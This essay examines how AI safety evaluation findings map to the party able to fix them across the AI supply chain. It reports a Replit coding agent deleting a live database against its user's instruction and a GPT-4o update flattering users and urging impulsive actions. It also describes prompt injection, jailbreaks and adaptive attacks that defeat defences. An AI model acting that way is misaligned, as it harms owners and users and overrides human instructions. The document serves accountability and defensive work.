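# Designing AI Safety Evaluations Around the Party That Can Fix What They Find

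## The parties behind an AI product and what each can change

An AI safety evaluation is a test, audit or investigation of how an AI system can fail. It might test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, or whether an agent with access to a computer does things its owner never asked for. Most AI products involve more than one organisation. One company trains the model, another builds an application around it, and a third may provide that application to its own customers or staff. An evaluation reduces harm only if someone makes a change in response, but the organisation that learns of a failure often does not control the part that failed.

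One example is Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of toys with chatbots inside, and Kumma had the worst results. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published the report in November 2025. Early in a conversation, the bear tended to answer a question about sex or drugs briefly and then change the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it went into graphic sexual detail and brought up practices the researchers had not mentioned. By default, Kumma ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had trained and FoloToy accessed over the internet. OpenAI had acknowledged that August that its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop harmful output) can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

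FoloToy could not repair that weakness because it had no access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The company could take the bear off sale, restrict its topics or put a different model inside. OpenAI could train a better model, but it did not write the bear's topic rules. When PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that build children's products on its models, OpenAI cited its usage policies, which make those companies responsible for keeping minors safe.

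### Who the parties are

The *developer* trains a model and controls its weights. A *hosting platform* runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it, usually through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The *integrator* builds an application or agent around the model, and the *deployer* uses that application on its own customers, staff or cases. The *user* talks to the application. An *auditor* evaluates the system from outside the organisations that build or run it, and can report on the system but not change it. *Upstream* means nearer to the model's training, and *downstream* means nearer to its use.

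One firm can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. In the Kumma case, OpenAI was the developer and host, while FoloToy was the integrator and deployer. The paper also records ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, so the host was separate from both the developer and the integrator.

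A party's role can also change with what it does. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government policy document, notes that a deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) becomes a developer too. Kumma's owners could pick a different model through a web page, a choice the integrator normally makes.

The terms "developer" and "deployer" are not used consistently, which causes confusion. OpenAI was referring to FoloToy when it announced that it had "suspended this developer", whereas NTIA counts companies that build a model into a larger system as deployers. Anyone reading a contract or policy has to check which company each term refers to.

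### What each party can change

The times below are rough orders of magnitude and differ a good deal between firms. The *system prompt* contains the standing instructions that an integrator places before the user's words. *Retrieval* is the step in which an application looks up documents and passes them to the model.

| Party | What it can change | How fast | Whom the change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
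| Developer | Training data and weights | Weeks to months | Everyone who moves to the new version |
| Hosting platform | Filters on the hosted model, access rules, which models it offers | Minutes to days | Every application on that model, or one customer if the host acts against a single account |
| Integrator | System prompt, retrieval, tools, permissions, choice of model | Hours to weeks | All users of one application |
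| Deployer | Business rules, staff procedures, the decision to switch off | At once for a switch-off, longer for procedures | Its own customers, staff or cases |
| User | Personal settings, whether to use the product | At once | One person or household |
| Auditor | Nothing in the system, only what it tests and whom it tells | Depends on the recipient | Depends on the recipient |

PIRG published its findings on FoloToy's Kumma bear on 13 November. By 20 November OpenAI had cut off FoloToy's access, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys but resumed before the end of the month, and Futurism found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the options for the bear. FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that it tightened the topic rules and added safeguards in a cloud control layer. Such safeguards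 can reach bears already in people's homes. FoloToy also quotes PIRG as saying that the bear was "better behaved" in a retest. That is encouraging, but several things may have changed between the two tests, including the model, so the retest cannot show which change caused the improvement.

OpenAI responded to the underlying weakness by pointing to a different model, GPT-5, which it told reporters was much more reliable over long conversations, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. An integrator that stays on GPT-4o does not get that improvement. The host can force integrators to switch by withdrawing the old model. OpenAI did this to users of its own chatbot when it announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous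 ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) criticised that step as far too late.

The fast measures tend to be blunt and miss things. Suspending FoloToy did not affect other toys that used OpenAI's models. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reported that PIRG later counted more than 20 of those. The suspension also did not address everything wrong with Kumma. OPB listed advice on lighting matches among the failures behind the suspension, but Murray and colleagues got their especially detailed instructions for striking a match while the bear was running Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI had no power over that conversation, but FoloToy did, because its own rules could apply whichever model the bear used.

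Publishing the weights takes most of these powers away from the developer. Once other people have downloaded the file, the developer can remove the official copy, release a corrected version and ask everyone to switch. It cannot alter or delete the copies on other people's machines, and it usually does not know who has them, so there is no equivalent of a product recall for an open-weight model. But whoever runs a copy can retrain it on their own machines without asking the developer, which firms building on GPT-4o could not do because OpenAI kept the weights. People can also use this freedom to train the safeguards out. Neumann and Singh (2026) note in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the software around an open model can remain a black box.

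### A finding, its cause, its remedy and the blame

A *finding* is a result of a test, audit or investigation showing that an AI system can fail, or has failed, in a specific way. One example is that Kumma, while running GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in long conversations. This finding does not establish the cause. Murray and colleagues linked it to the weakening of safeguards that OpenAI had acknowledged, which is plausible, but FoloToy's own thin rules may have contributed as much.

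The other toys in the test also suggest this. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, stayed within its limits even in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, forgot nearly everything from one prompt to the next, so a long conversation could hardly develop. Neither comparison is conclusive, because Murray and colleagues could not establish which models the two toys used, though Grok's privacy policy names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data.

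A *remedy* is a change that removes a failure, makes it rarer or limits its harm, and a *remedy holder* is a party with the access and authority to make that change. One failure can have several remedies with different holders. OpenAI could train a model whose safeguards last longer. FoloToy could add a filter, or clear the bear's memory every few minutes. A parent could put the bear away. Clearing the memory would not fix the weakness in GPT-4o, but it could keep the bear out of the long conversations in which it failed, so the best place to fix a failure may not be where it began.

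A finding is *actionable* when it gives a party that can act on it enough information to choose and carry out a remedy. How much is enough depends on the party. "The bear talks about sex" is enough for a parent or a shop. FoloToy would want to know which model was selected, how long the conversation had run and what the researcher said. OpenAI would want to know whether the model does the same thing without FoloToy's software, which PIRG's tests of finished toys could not establish.

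The law does not always place blame on a party that can fix the problem. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, give an example from European data protection law, where the "controller" is the party primarily responsible for how an organisation handles personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has held that several parties can be controllers in one processing chain, and that a party with influence over the processing can be a controller even if it never has access to the data. Such a party may be legally responsible for something it cannot inspect or correct. According to a review of the paper on the legal site Jotwell, most proposed rules are written on the assumption that a single entity has the power to control the system.

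One incident can involve three parties: a developer whose training caused the failure, an integrator whose filter could stop it this week, and a deployer sued by an injured customer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) offers one of several frameworks for deciding who ought to act, and would divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The more immediate danger is that an auditor confuses who is to blame with who can fix the failure, and sends the report only to whoever looks guilty. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes every boundary between organisations as an opportunity to deflect blame, and a report that reads as an accusation probably makes deflection more likely.

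### Few firms upstream, and little sight between the parties

Only a small number of firms can fix problems in the model itself. Cen and colleagues gathered more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected tenth held 80% of the ties. The share was 85.5% in computing hardware and 84.6% in models, and lowest in data, at 71.1%. Counting supply relationships alone, 852 organisations were within two steps downstream of OpenAI, which gives some idea of how widely a flaw in a popular model, or a fix for it, could spread.

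The map counts reported ties, not sales, and Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. But their search started from 36 model providers, so coverage is densest around those firms and may exaggerate their prominence. They also conclude that concentration is rising. The top tenth's share and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, have both trended upwards, but so has the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same spread of ties, which on its own suggests less concentration. The evidence that concentration is high looks much stronger than the evidence that it is rising.

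Concentration also affects which party can get the other to act. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a provider depends little on any one customer, while a customer may depend on the provider for functions essential to its business. OpenAI could suspend FoloToy within days, but a toymaker that wanted a change to GPT-4o had no comparable way to make OpenAI act.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that a company in the supply chain behind an AI product may know little about others even one or two steps away. An integrator may learn of an upstream problem only when its own product starts behaving oddly, and may then struggle to work out where the problem arose or what to do about it. Their argument is conceptual, not empirical, but later work describes one way this lack of visibility arises. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, which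 can significantly alter how the model behaves, and each sees only the prompt it wrote. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that firms probably keep what they know about risks to themselves for reasons of commercial confidentiality. It also notes that some risks come from the combination of parts and appear only in use, so no supplier had any information about them to pass on.

Companies upstream can also know little about how their models are used. NTIA recommends that developers tell deployers what a model is for, and that deployers report back on what they changed and what happened. In practice, little information may be exchanged, even at sign-up. A company that never asks what customers are building will not know that its model is inside a toy until somebody else finds out. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that when PIRG went through the sign-up process for developer accounts,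 OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build.

Auditors have the least access. After the suspension, Futurism saw OpenAI's models offered in FoloToy's web portal. AFP, the French news agency, reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a ByteDance platform. Both may have been true, at different times or in different settings. A tester with a new finding about the bear would first have had to work out whether its model came from OpenAI, ByteDance or someone else.

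## How to decide which party should fix a problem

A tester who has worked out which companies supplied the model, the hosting and the application still has to decide which of them to ask for a change. Google and two industry groups have published schemes that match types of problems to the parties responsible for them. All three come from computer security, so their examples are mostly attacks and data leaks, but the same approach is useful for other failures too.

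### Three published schemes

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has the simplest scheme. Google's *Risks* lists 15 risks and labels each one "Who can mitigate", naming model creators, model consumers or both. *Model creators* train or develop models, and *model consumers* use models to build products, so most consumers are integrators. Google assigns four risks to creators alone, including data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), five to consumers alone and six to both. The shared risks include prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that a model reads and the model follows them.

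Each risk is labeled with the party that can fix it, which may not be the party that introduced it. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* records the two separately. Google regards insecure output, such as a marketing email with a link to malware, as inherent in models because their output is unpredictable. But it labels this risk only with consumers, because the remedy is to check the output before passing it on.

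Two roles, creator and consumer, are too few for some risks. Google assigns "rogue actions", in which an agent does something nobody intended, to consumers alone because they control the agent's permissions. But Google also lists errors in planning and reasoning among the causes, and a developer can presumably train a model to make fewer of those. Google assigns excessive data handling only to creators, though its own example is Samsung, a customer that applied a remedy itself by banning ChatGPT after finding that source code had leaked through prompts. Hosting platforms and companies that buy a finished application have no obvious place in the scheme.

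The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project with contributors such as Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, gives a more detailed answer in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It also defines eight roles, and its central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The Coalition wants to end the familiar argument in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model.

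The framework uses a management convention in which the accountable party answers for the result and the responsible party does the work. These can be different companies. For identity and access management, which controls who can log in and what they can reach, the Coalition makes the deploying organisation accountable and the cloud platform responsible. An auditor who reports a fault in that component only to the deploying organisation may have to wait for it to pass the report to the cloud platform.

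Who is accountable also depends on how a company buys its AI. The company is responsible for the system prompt if it builds on a managed platform, but the application developer is responsible for it if the company buys a finished service. In either case, the model provider is responsible for the safety prompts built into the model.

The third scheme is the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a spreadsheet of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud computing. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 controls in the current version, each assigned to one or more of the types of company involved. Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, describes this as shared responsibility between four types of provider. The Alliance also writes guidance for a fifth role, the customer.

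The role names in the three schemes overlap in confusing ways. These are the nearest equivalents:

| Party | Google | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model creator | Model provider | Model provider |
| Hosting platform | No separate role | AI platform provider, AI model serving | Cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider |
| Integrator | Model consumer | Application developer, agentic platform and framework provider | Application provider |
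| Deployer | No separate role | AI system governance | AI customer |
| User | No separate role | AI system users | No separate role |

The Coalition's remaining role is the data provider, which supplies data to developers and integrators.

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is strongest on what each company should do internally. Under the remediation control in the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a provider should name a person or team for every audit finding and check afterwards that the fix worked. The guidelines mention coordinating fixes across the model, orchestration and application layers, but they give every type of provider the same instructions and require each to assign ownership only for the part of the lifecycle it handles. Three companies could each follow this control fully and still leave no one responsible for a problem that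 arises between their parts of the system. The Alliance also says each provider's independent assessments should focus on the components under that provider's responsibility, so an assessor may never examine such a problem.

### One leak with four remedies

The Coalition tests its own scheme on an imaginary incident. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a database connected to it. The Coalition for Secure AI gives four parties something to answer for:

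- The model provider answers for how susceptible the base model is to prompt injection, and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card, the information sheet that comes with a model.
- The platform answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping each customer's processes separate, which limit how far an attack can spread.
- The application developer, or integrator, answers for guardrails, checks on input, and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
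- The deployer answers for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot could reach, and having procedures ready for an incident.

The one-party rule holds only for individual components. Each component has a single owner, but four companies still have work to do after this failure. The Coalition seems to intend this reading, since it wants people to ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each?" An auditor who applies the rule to the whole failure would report it to one company when several need to know about it.

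The four remedies also differ in what they could achieve. Separating customers' processes would protect other companies on the same platform, but it would probably not have stopped this leak, because the chatbot had a legitimate connection to the database. The developer could train the model to be harder to fool, but Google calls prompt injection an inherent risk of AI models, so training would probably make such attacks rarer without ending them. The integrator's access controls could keep the data safe even when an injection succeeds, if the chatbot cannot reach records it does not need.

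Those access controls depend on the deployer, though, because the integrator builds them but the deployer decides which data they protect. If the deployer has marked the whole customer table as suitable for the chatbot, the controls can work exactly as specified and the data will still leak. The rule still holds if the controls and the data classification are treated as separate components, but a lasting fix requires both the integrator and the deployer to act.

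In two cases, the Coalition has parties share accountability instead of naming a single owner. When a company builds on a managed platform, the Coalition lists accountability as "shared" for the documents that the application retrieves and passes to the model. These documents are a common route for prompt injection because an attacker can plant instructions in them. For agents at the top two of six levels of autonomy, the agent platform's provider and the application developer share accountability for what the agent does.

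In a blog post about the framework, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) gives the example of an agent that negotiates contracts with suppliers for a financial firm. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for the limits on what it can agree to, and the firm for the business rules and for when a human must step in. If the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept, any of the three may need to fix something. The Coalition advises deciding who is responsible for that failure before deployment. This is sensible, but an outside auditor usually arrives later and may not see what the companies agreed.

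The framework also has no penalties. The Coalition leaves it to law and contracts to cover enforcement, liability and the obligation to make repairs. An auditor can use the framework to decide whom to contact, but it gives nobody a new reason to act.

### The cheapest cost avoider

When several parties could each prevent the same harm, someone has to choose which one should do it. Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, developed an influential answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), and Calabresi and Melamed (1972) condensed it into a few lines in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. The aim is to minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. "Cost" includes losses that have no market price, such as the loss of a leg.

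In a world where everyone had perfect information and bargaining cost nothing, it would not matter for efficiency who had to bear the loss at first. If a developer could prevent a $100,000 leak for $10,000, either it would do so to avoid the bill or the people facing the loss would pay it to. Real bargaining is slow and expensive, so the starting point matters. Calabresi and Melamed reason as follows:

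1. The law should encourage informed choices between the benefits of an activity and its costs, and between harm and the cost of avoiding it.
2. If nobody is sure whether a benefit is worth its cost, the cost should fall on whoever is best placed to judge.
3. For accidents and pollution, this suggests putting the cost on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, the *cheapest cost avoider*.
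4. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily get the right party to act. Calabresi's book calls this party the "best briber".
5. Because no market works perfectly, someone still has to judge whether bargaining or a direct order will come closer to the best result.

The principle settles who should pay, on the theory that a party facing the loss has a reason to prevent it. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes it as a simpler replacement for liability based on fault. An auditor cannot make anyone pay, but can still ask who could prevent the harm most cheaply.

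Some invented figures show how the answer can change. Suppose a prompt injection flaw costs each application $100,000 a year in expected losses. Each integrator can spend $10,000 on access controls that prevent 80% of its losses. The developer can spend $2 million on training that also prevents 80%, and this helps every application at once. If both act, suppose that the access controls stop 80% of whatever gets past the training, leaving 4% of the original losses. Adding the cost of the fixes to the losses that remain gives these totals for the first year:

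| Who acts | 1 application | 200 applications | 500 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrators only | $30,000 | $6 million | $15 million |
| Developer only | $2.02 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Both | $2.014 million | $4.8 million | $9 million |

For a single application, the integrator is easily the cheapest cost avoider. Beyond 200 applications, fixing the flaw costs the developer less than it costs all the integrators combined, even though the flaw and the fixes are the same. An auditor who has tested one product sees only the costs in the first column and will tend to favour the integrator.

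At 500 applications, the cheapest option is for both parties to act, which is awkward for a principle meant to pick one party. The simple version of the principle works best when one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. In the Coalition's example, the integrator's lock and the deployer's classification depend on each other, so asking which is cheaper does not help much.

A more basic difficulty is that auditors, like others outside these companies, generally lack the figures. The developer knows roughly what retraining would cost, and each integrator may know its own losses. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge the same problem for governments, noting that a central decision-maker would find it exceedingly difficult and costly to learn the costs and benefits of many activities.

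When it is unclear who can best fix a problem, one fallback is to assign it to the "best briber", the party best placed to get others to fix it. In AI, that is often an upstream company such as the model's host, which can suspend a customer, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. But that power is of little use if the host doesn't know what its customers are building.

Cost is also only one consideration. Calabresi and Melamed weigh efficiency alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice. A parent could have prevented the worst conversations with FoloToy's Kumma bear at no cost by putting it away, but only if they knew what it would say. Few people would conclude that parents should be responsible for fixing the bear.

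### Five questions to ask about each remedy

Without reliable cost figures, an auditor needs a rougher method. It helps to list the possible remedies first and then ask the same five questions about each one:

1. **Who has the access?** Someone must be able to change the weights, the filter, the prompt or the permissions in question.
2. **Who can act soonest?** This matters most when people are being harmed now.
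3. **At what cost?** The cost includes engineers' time, and also anything useful that the product can no longer do.
4. **How many users does the change protect?** A fix in one application leaves every other application on the same model as it was.
5. **Who has the knowledge?** Whoever makes the change has to understand both the failure and the setting in which it happens.

The answers below for the leaking chatbot are rough judgements about a typical system, and the details of a real one could change any of them.

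| Remedy | Access | How soon | Cost | Whom it protects | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the database | Deployer | At once | The chatbot becomes much less useful | The deployer's customers | The deployer knows which data are sensitive |
| Limit each request to the records of the customer who is asking | Integrator | Days to weeks | Some engineering | All users of the application | The integrator knows the code but needs the deployer's data rules |
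| Separate customers' processes more strictly | Platform | Weeks or more | Changes to shared infrastructure | Other companies on the platform | The platform knows its own systems |
| Train the model to resist injected instructions | Developer | Weeks to months | High, but shared by many applications | Everyone who moves to the new version | The developer knows the model but needs the text of the attack |

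Several parties then act in sequence. The deployer disconnects the database today. The integrator narrows the chatbot's access, using rules from the deployer, and then they can reconnect the database. Meanwhile, the developer receives the text of the attack and can use it in training the next version. The platform only has to check that nothing reached its other customers.

The quickest fixes usually protect the fewest people, so it makes sense to pair a stopgap downstream with a request for a lasting fix upstream. If the auditor can pursue only one remedy, they should choose based on the severity of the harm. A chatbot that is leaking data today needs to be disconnected, but a minor weakness in a popular model can wait for the developer to fix it.

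Knowledge is different from the other four because an auditor can supply it. An auditor can send the developer the exact attack or tell the deployer which table leaked, but cannot give a company access to the weights or make retraining cheaper. So a party that has access but lacks knowledge is still a good candidate to receive the report.

### Should the duty fall upstream or downstream?

Auditors can answer these questions one finding at a time, but legislators and regulators have to decide in advance who should be responsible for preventing harm from thousands of systems they have never seen. They disagree about who that should be.

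In a comment to the US government agency NTIA, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged regulators to focus on "operators", the parties that deploy AI systems, because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. NTIA adds that some risks cannot be identified before deployment, and that downstream companies may fine-tune a model in ways that make it safer or more dangerous.

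Some rulings already follow this logic. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The airline lost in 2024 and had to pay $812.02. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and the Dutch data protection authority rejected this. Both results are easy to defend because the deployer had chosen to use the system and could have stopped.

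The case for regulating developers rests on what they know about their models and what they control. NTIA accepts that developers make critical decisions early on, know things about their models that nobody else does, and may be best placed to manage certain risks. It also says that some systems should not go into use until an independent party has evaluated them. ARC, an AI safety research group, told the agency that a thorough evaluation requires access to fine-tuning as well as testing under the conditions of intended use. Deployers of closed models often cannot give evaluators that access.

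*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* makes a third argument, that current rules hold users responsible for risks they cannot see. By "users" it mainly means deployers, firms such as banks that apply AI in their own business. A bank knows how it will use an agent and the developer knows how the model tends to fail, but neither knows what the other does. The paper concludes that the bank is liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. It proposes keeping the bank as the main responsible party and extending some duties to suppliers. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, although the proposal would mean more regulation for companies like Microsoft.

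Much of the disagreement is about whether deployers can pressure their suppliers. If they can, regulating deployers may be enough, because a bank facing a fine will demand better information and safer models in its contracts. If they cannot, the deployer pays for failures it cannot prevent, and the developer has less reason to prevent them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* predicts that suppliers will resist such contract terms for agents, because an agent's unwanted actions are hard to foresee.

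British financial regulation is a partly encouraging precedent. Its outsourcing rules require firms to secure certain terms from their suppliers, which has led suppliers to offer contracts written for finance. But a small toymaker lacks the bargaining power of a bank, which is a valuable customer backed by a regulator.

Regulators can also oversee suppliers directly. Britain's Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. According to the same paper, all the major model suppliers are likely to become candidates once banks rely on them. The paper also lists possible problems: foreign governments may object, regulators may lack the expertise to use the information they receive, and a supplier could face contradictory rules from many countries.

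Placing the whole duty on deployers may also discourage testing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a firm that does little monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, whereas careful monitoring produces evidence that the firm knew about a problem. A bank that evaluates its agent thoroughly could therefore have written proof of a flaw that only the developer can fix.

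## Which party can fix which type of failure

The five questions about access, speed, cost, reach and knowledge tend to have similar answers for failures of the same type, so an auditor who recognises the type has a good first guess at whom to contact. This section covers eight common types. The main remedy holder is the developer or the integrator for most of them, but for the last it is somebody outside the AI industry.

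### Dangerous capabilities in the weights

Some tests check whether a model could help a person do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Such an ability is stored in the model's weights, so only the developer can remove it or decide not to release the model.

Many developers have announced how they would respond. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the published policies of 12 companies. All 12 promise safeguards on how people can use a model, and 11 promise to protect the weights from theft. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. The comparison does not test whether the companies have kept these commitments. Most of the measures restrict access to the capability without removing it.

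Anthropic gave only about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains that the company had not released such models to the public because no developer, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards against misuse. Restricting access works only while the weights stay secret and nobody else trains an equally capable model, and Anthropic expected other companies to train one soon.

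Taking the capability out is harder, because dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep it out from the start by filtering texts related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtered models resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of such text. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so an integrator that adds a search tool could give back some of what the developer left out.

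Until the developer acts, a hosting platform can vet its customers and filter requests on the dangerous subject. An integrator can limit its product to the topics it needs.

### Requests that get past refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A *jailbreak* is a request worded so that the model answers anyway. Google classifies jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. Its remedies are training against attacks and checking the model's inputs and outputs.

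The quickest of these remedies is a filter on the server, which the host (often the developer itself) can add without retraining the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports tests of such filters at Anthropic. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against the same model with filters. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

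Those figures describe attacks that a machine wrote in advance, but people who can see how a filter responds will change their approach. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels. The remedy is partial, though it makes attacks take much more work.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted something like this in *Securing AI*, an early report on flaws in machine learning that draws on sources from 2021. It warned that fixes would often be only partial and would cost money or reduce performance, so more of the work would fall on users. The prediction about fixes fits jailbreaks well. The prediction about users looks weaker for hosted models, because a company that runs the model for everyone can update its filter centrally. It fits open models better, since each person who runs a copy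 decides whether to use a filter.

An integrator cannot retrain the model to change what it refuses, but it can limit the topics its application will discuss and add its own filter. For example, a homework helper can decline every question about explosives without becoming much less useful.

### Flattery and other trained habits

Training can also give a model a bad habit that shows up in ordinary conversation, with no attacker involved. One such habit is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

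The problem came from how OpenAI had trained the update. At this stage of training, the model writes responses, several *reward signals* score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not report an experiment that isolated one cause.

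OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, as expected with a model that flatters. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model based on the favourable numbers.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and other signals to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, about three days after completing the release, it began the full repair by restoring the previous version of the model. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

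Few remedy holders will be in as good a position as OpenAI was. It had trained the model, hosted it and built the application, so no company had to report the problem to another, and it still had the older version. An integrator that noticed the same flattery in its own product could have rewritten its system prompt, as OpenAI did on Sunday. It could have returned to an older version, as OpenAI did on Monday, only if its host still offered one. Any user could report that the chatbot agreed with everything, but only OpenAI could connect this to the thumbs-up button.

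The rollback removed what the update had added, but it probably did not eliminate GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before April, and after the rollback it still planned to change its training methods and system prompts to reduce flattery. It also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user numbers look good. OpenAI's account contains no measurements of flattery before and after the rollback, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

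### Instructions planted in data that an agent reads

Any email, web page or document that an agent reads can contain a prompt injection. The two main defences are for the developer to train the agent to resist them and for the integrator to limit what the agent can do. Researchers have measured both.

Training has made these attacks less successful. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an automated attacker, which could try many techniques in each scenario, had a success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser. That result reflects new safeguards around the model as well as its training. Anthropic still called 1% a meaningful risk, which seems right because an attacker who can plant text on a busy website gets many attempts.

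Low attack success rates in this area have also often not lasted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, including several defences based on training. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers put more effort into each attack than many real criminals would, but a defence that works only against people who haven't studied it is a weak basis for letting an agent handle money.

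Limits built into the application do not depend on the model recognising the attack. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL on this principle:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for the task.
2. A separate model reads the emails and web pages, but it has no tools and cannot act on anything.
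3. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, such as sending a file, the software checks the data and the recipient against a set of rules.

Text hidden in an email can still affect what the reading model extracts from that email, but it cannot add a new step to the program, and the rules can stop the agent from sending private data to a stranger. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% with this protection, while an unprotected system completed 84%.

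The Anthropic and CaMeL figures come from different tests, so they should not be used to rank the two remedies. Training lowers the odds that an attack works, while CaMeL rules out certain actions however persuasive the attack is, as long as somebody has written the right rules. CaMeL does not prevent every harm, since planted text could still make a summary of a document false.

The integrator is therefore the main party that can fix the problem when an agent can do something harmful, and the developer's training is a useful second safeguard. The deployer can help immediately by removing the agent's access to sensitive data, as in the Coalition for Secure AI's example of the leaking chatbot.

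### Excessive permissions

An agent with more access than its task requires can do damage even without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted a live database during a trial by Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. As the integrator, Replit could make both changes without retraining a model. Lemkin's instruction was only text in a prompt, which a model may fail to follow. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete the records even if it ignores its instructions.

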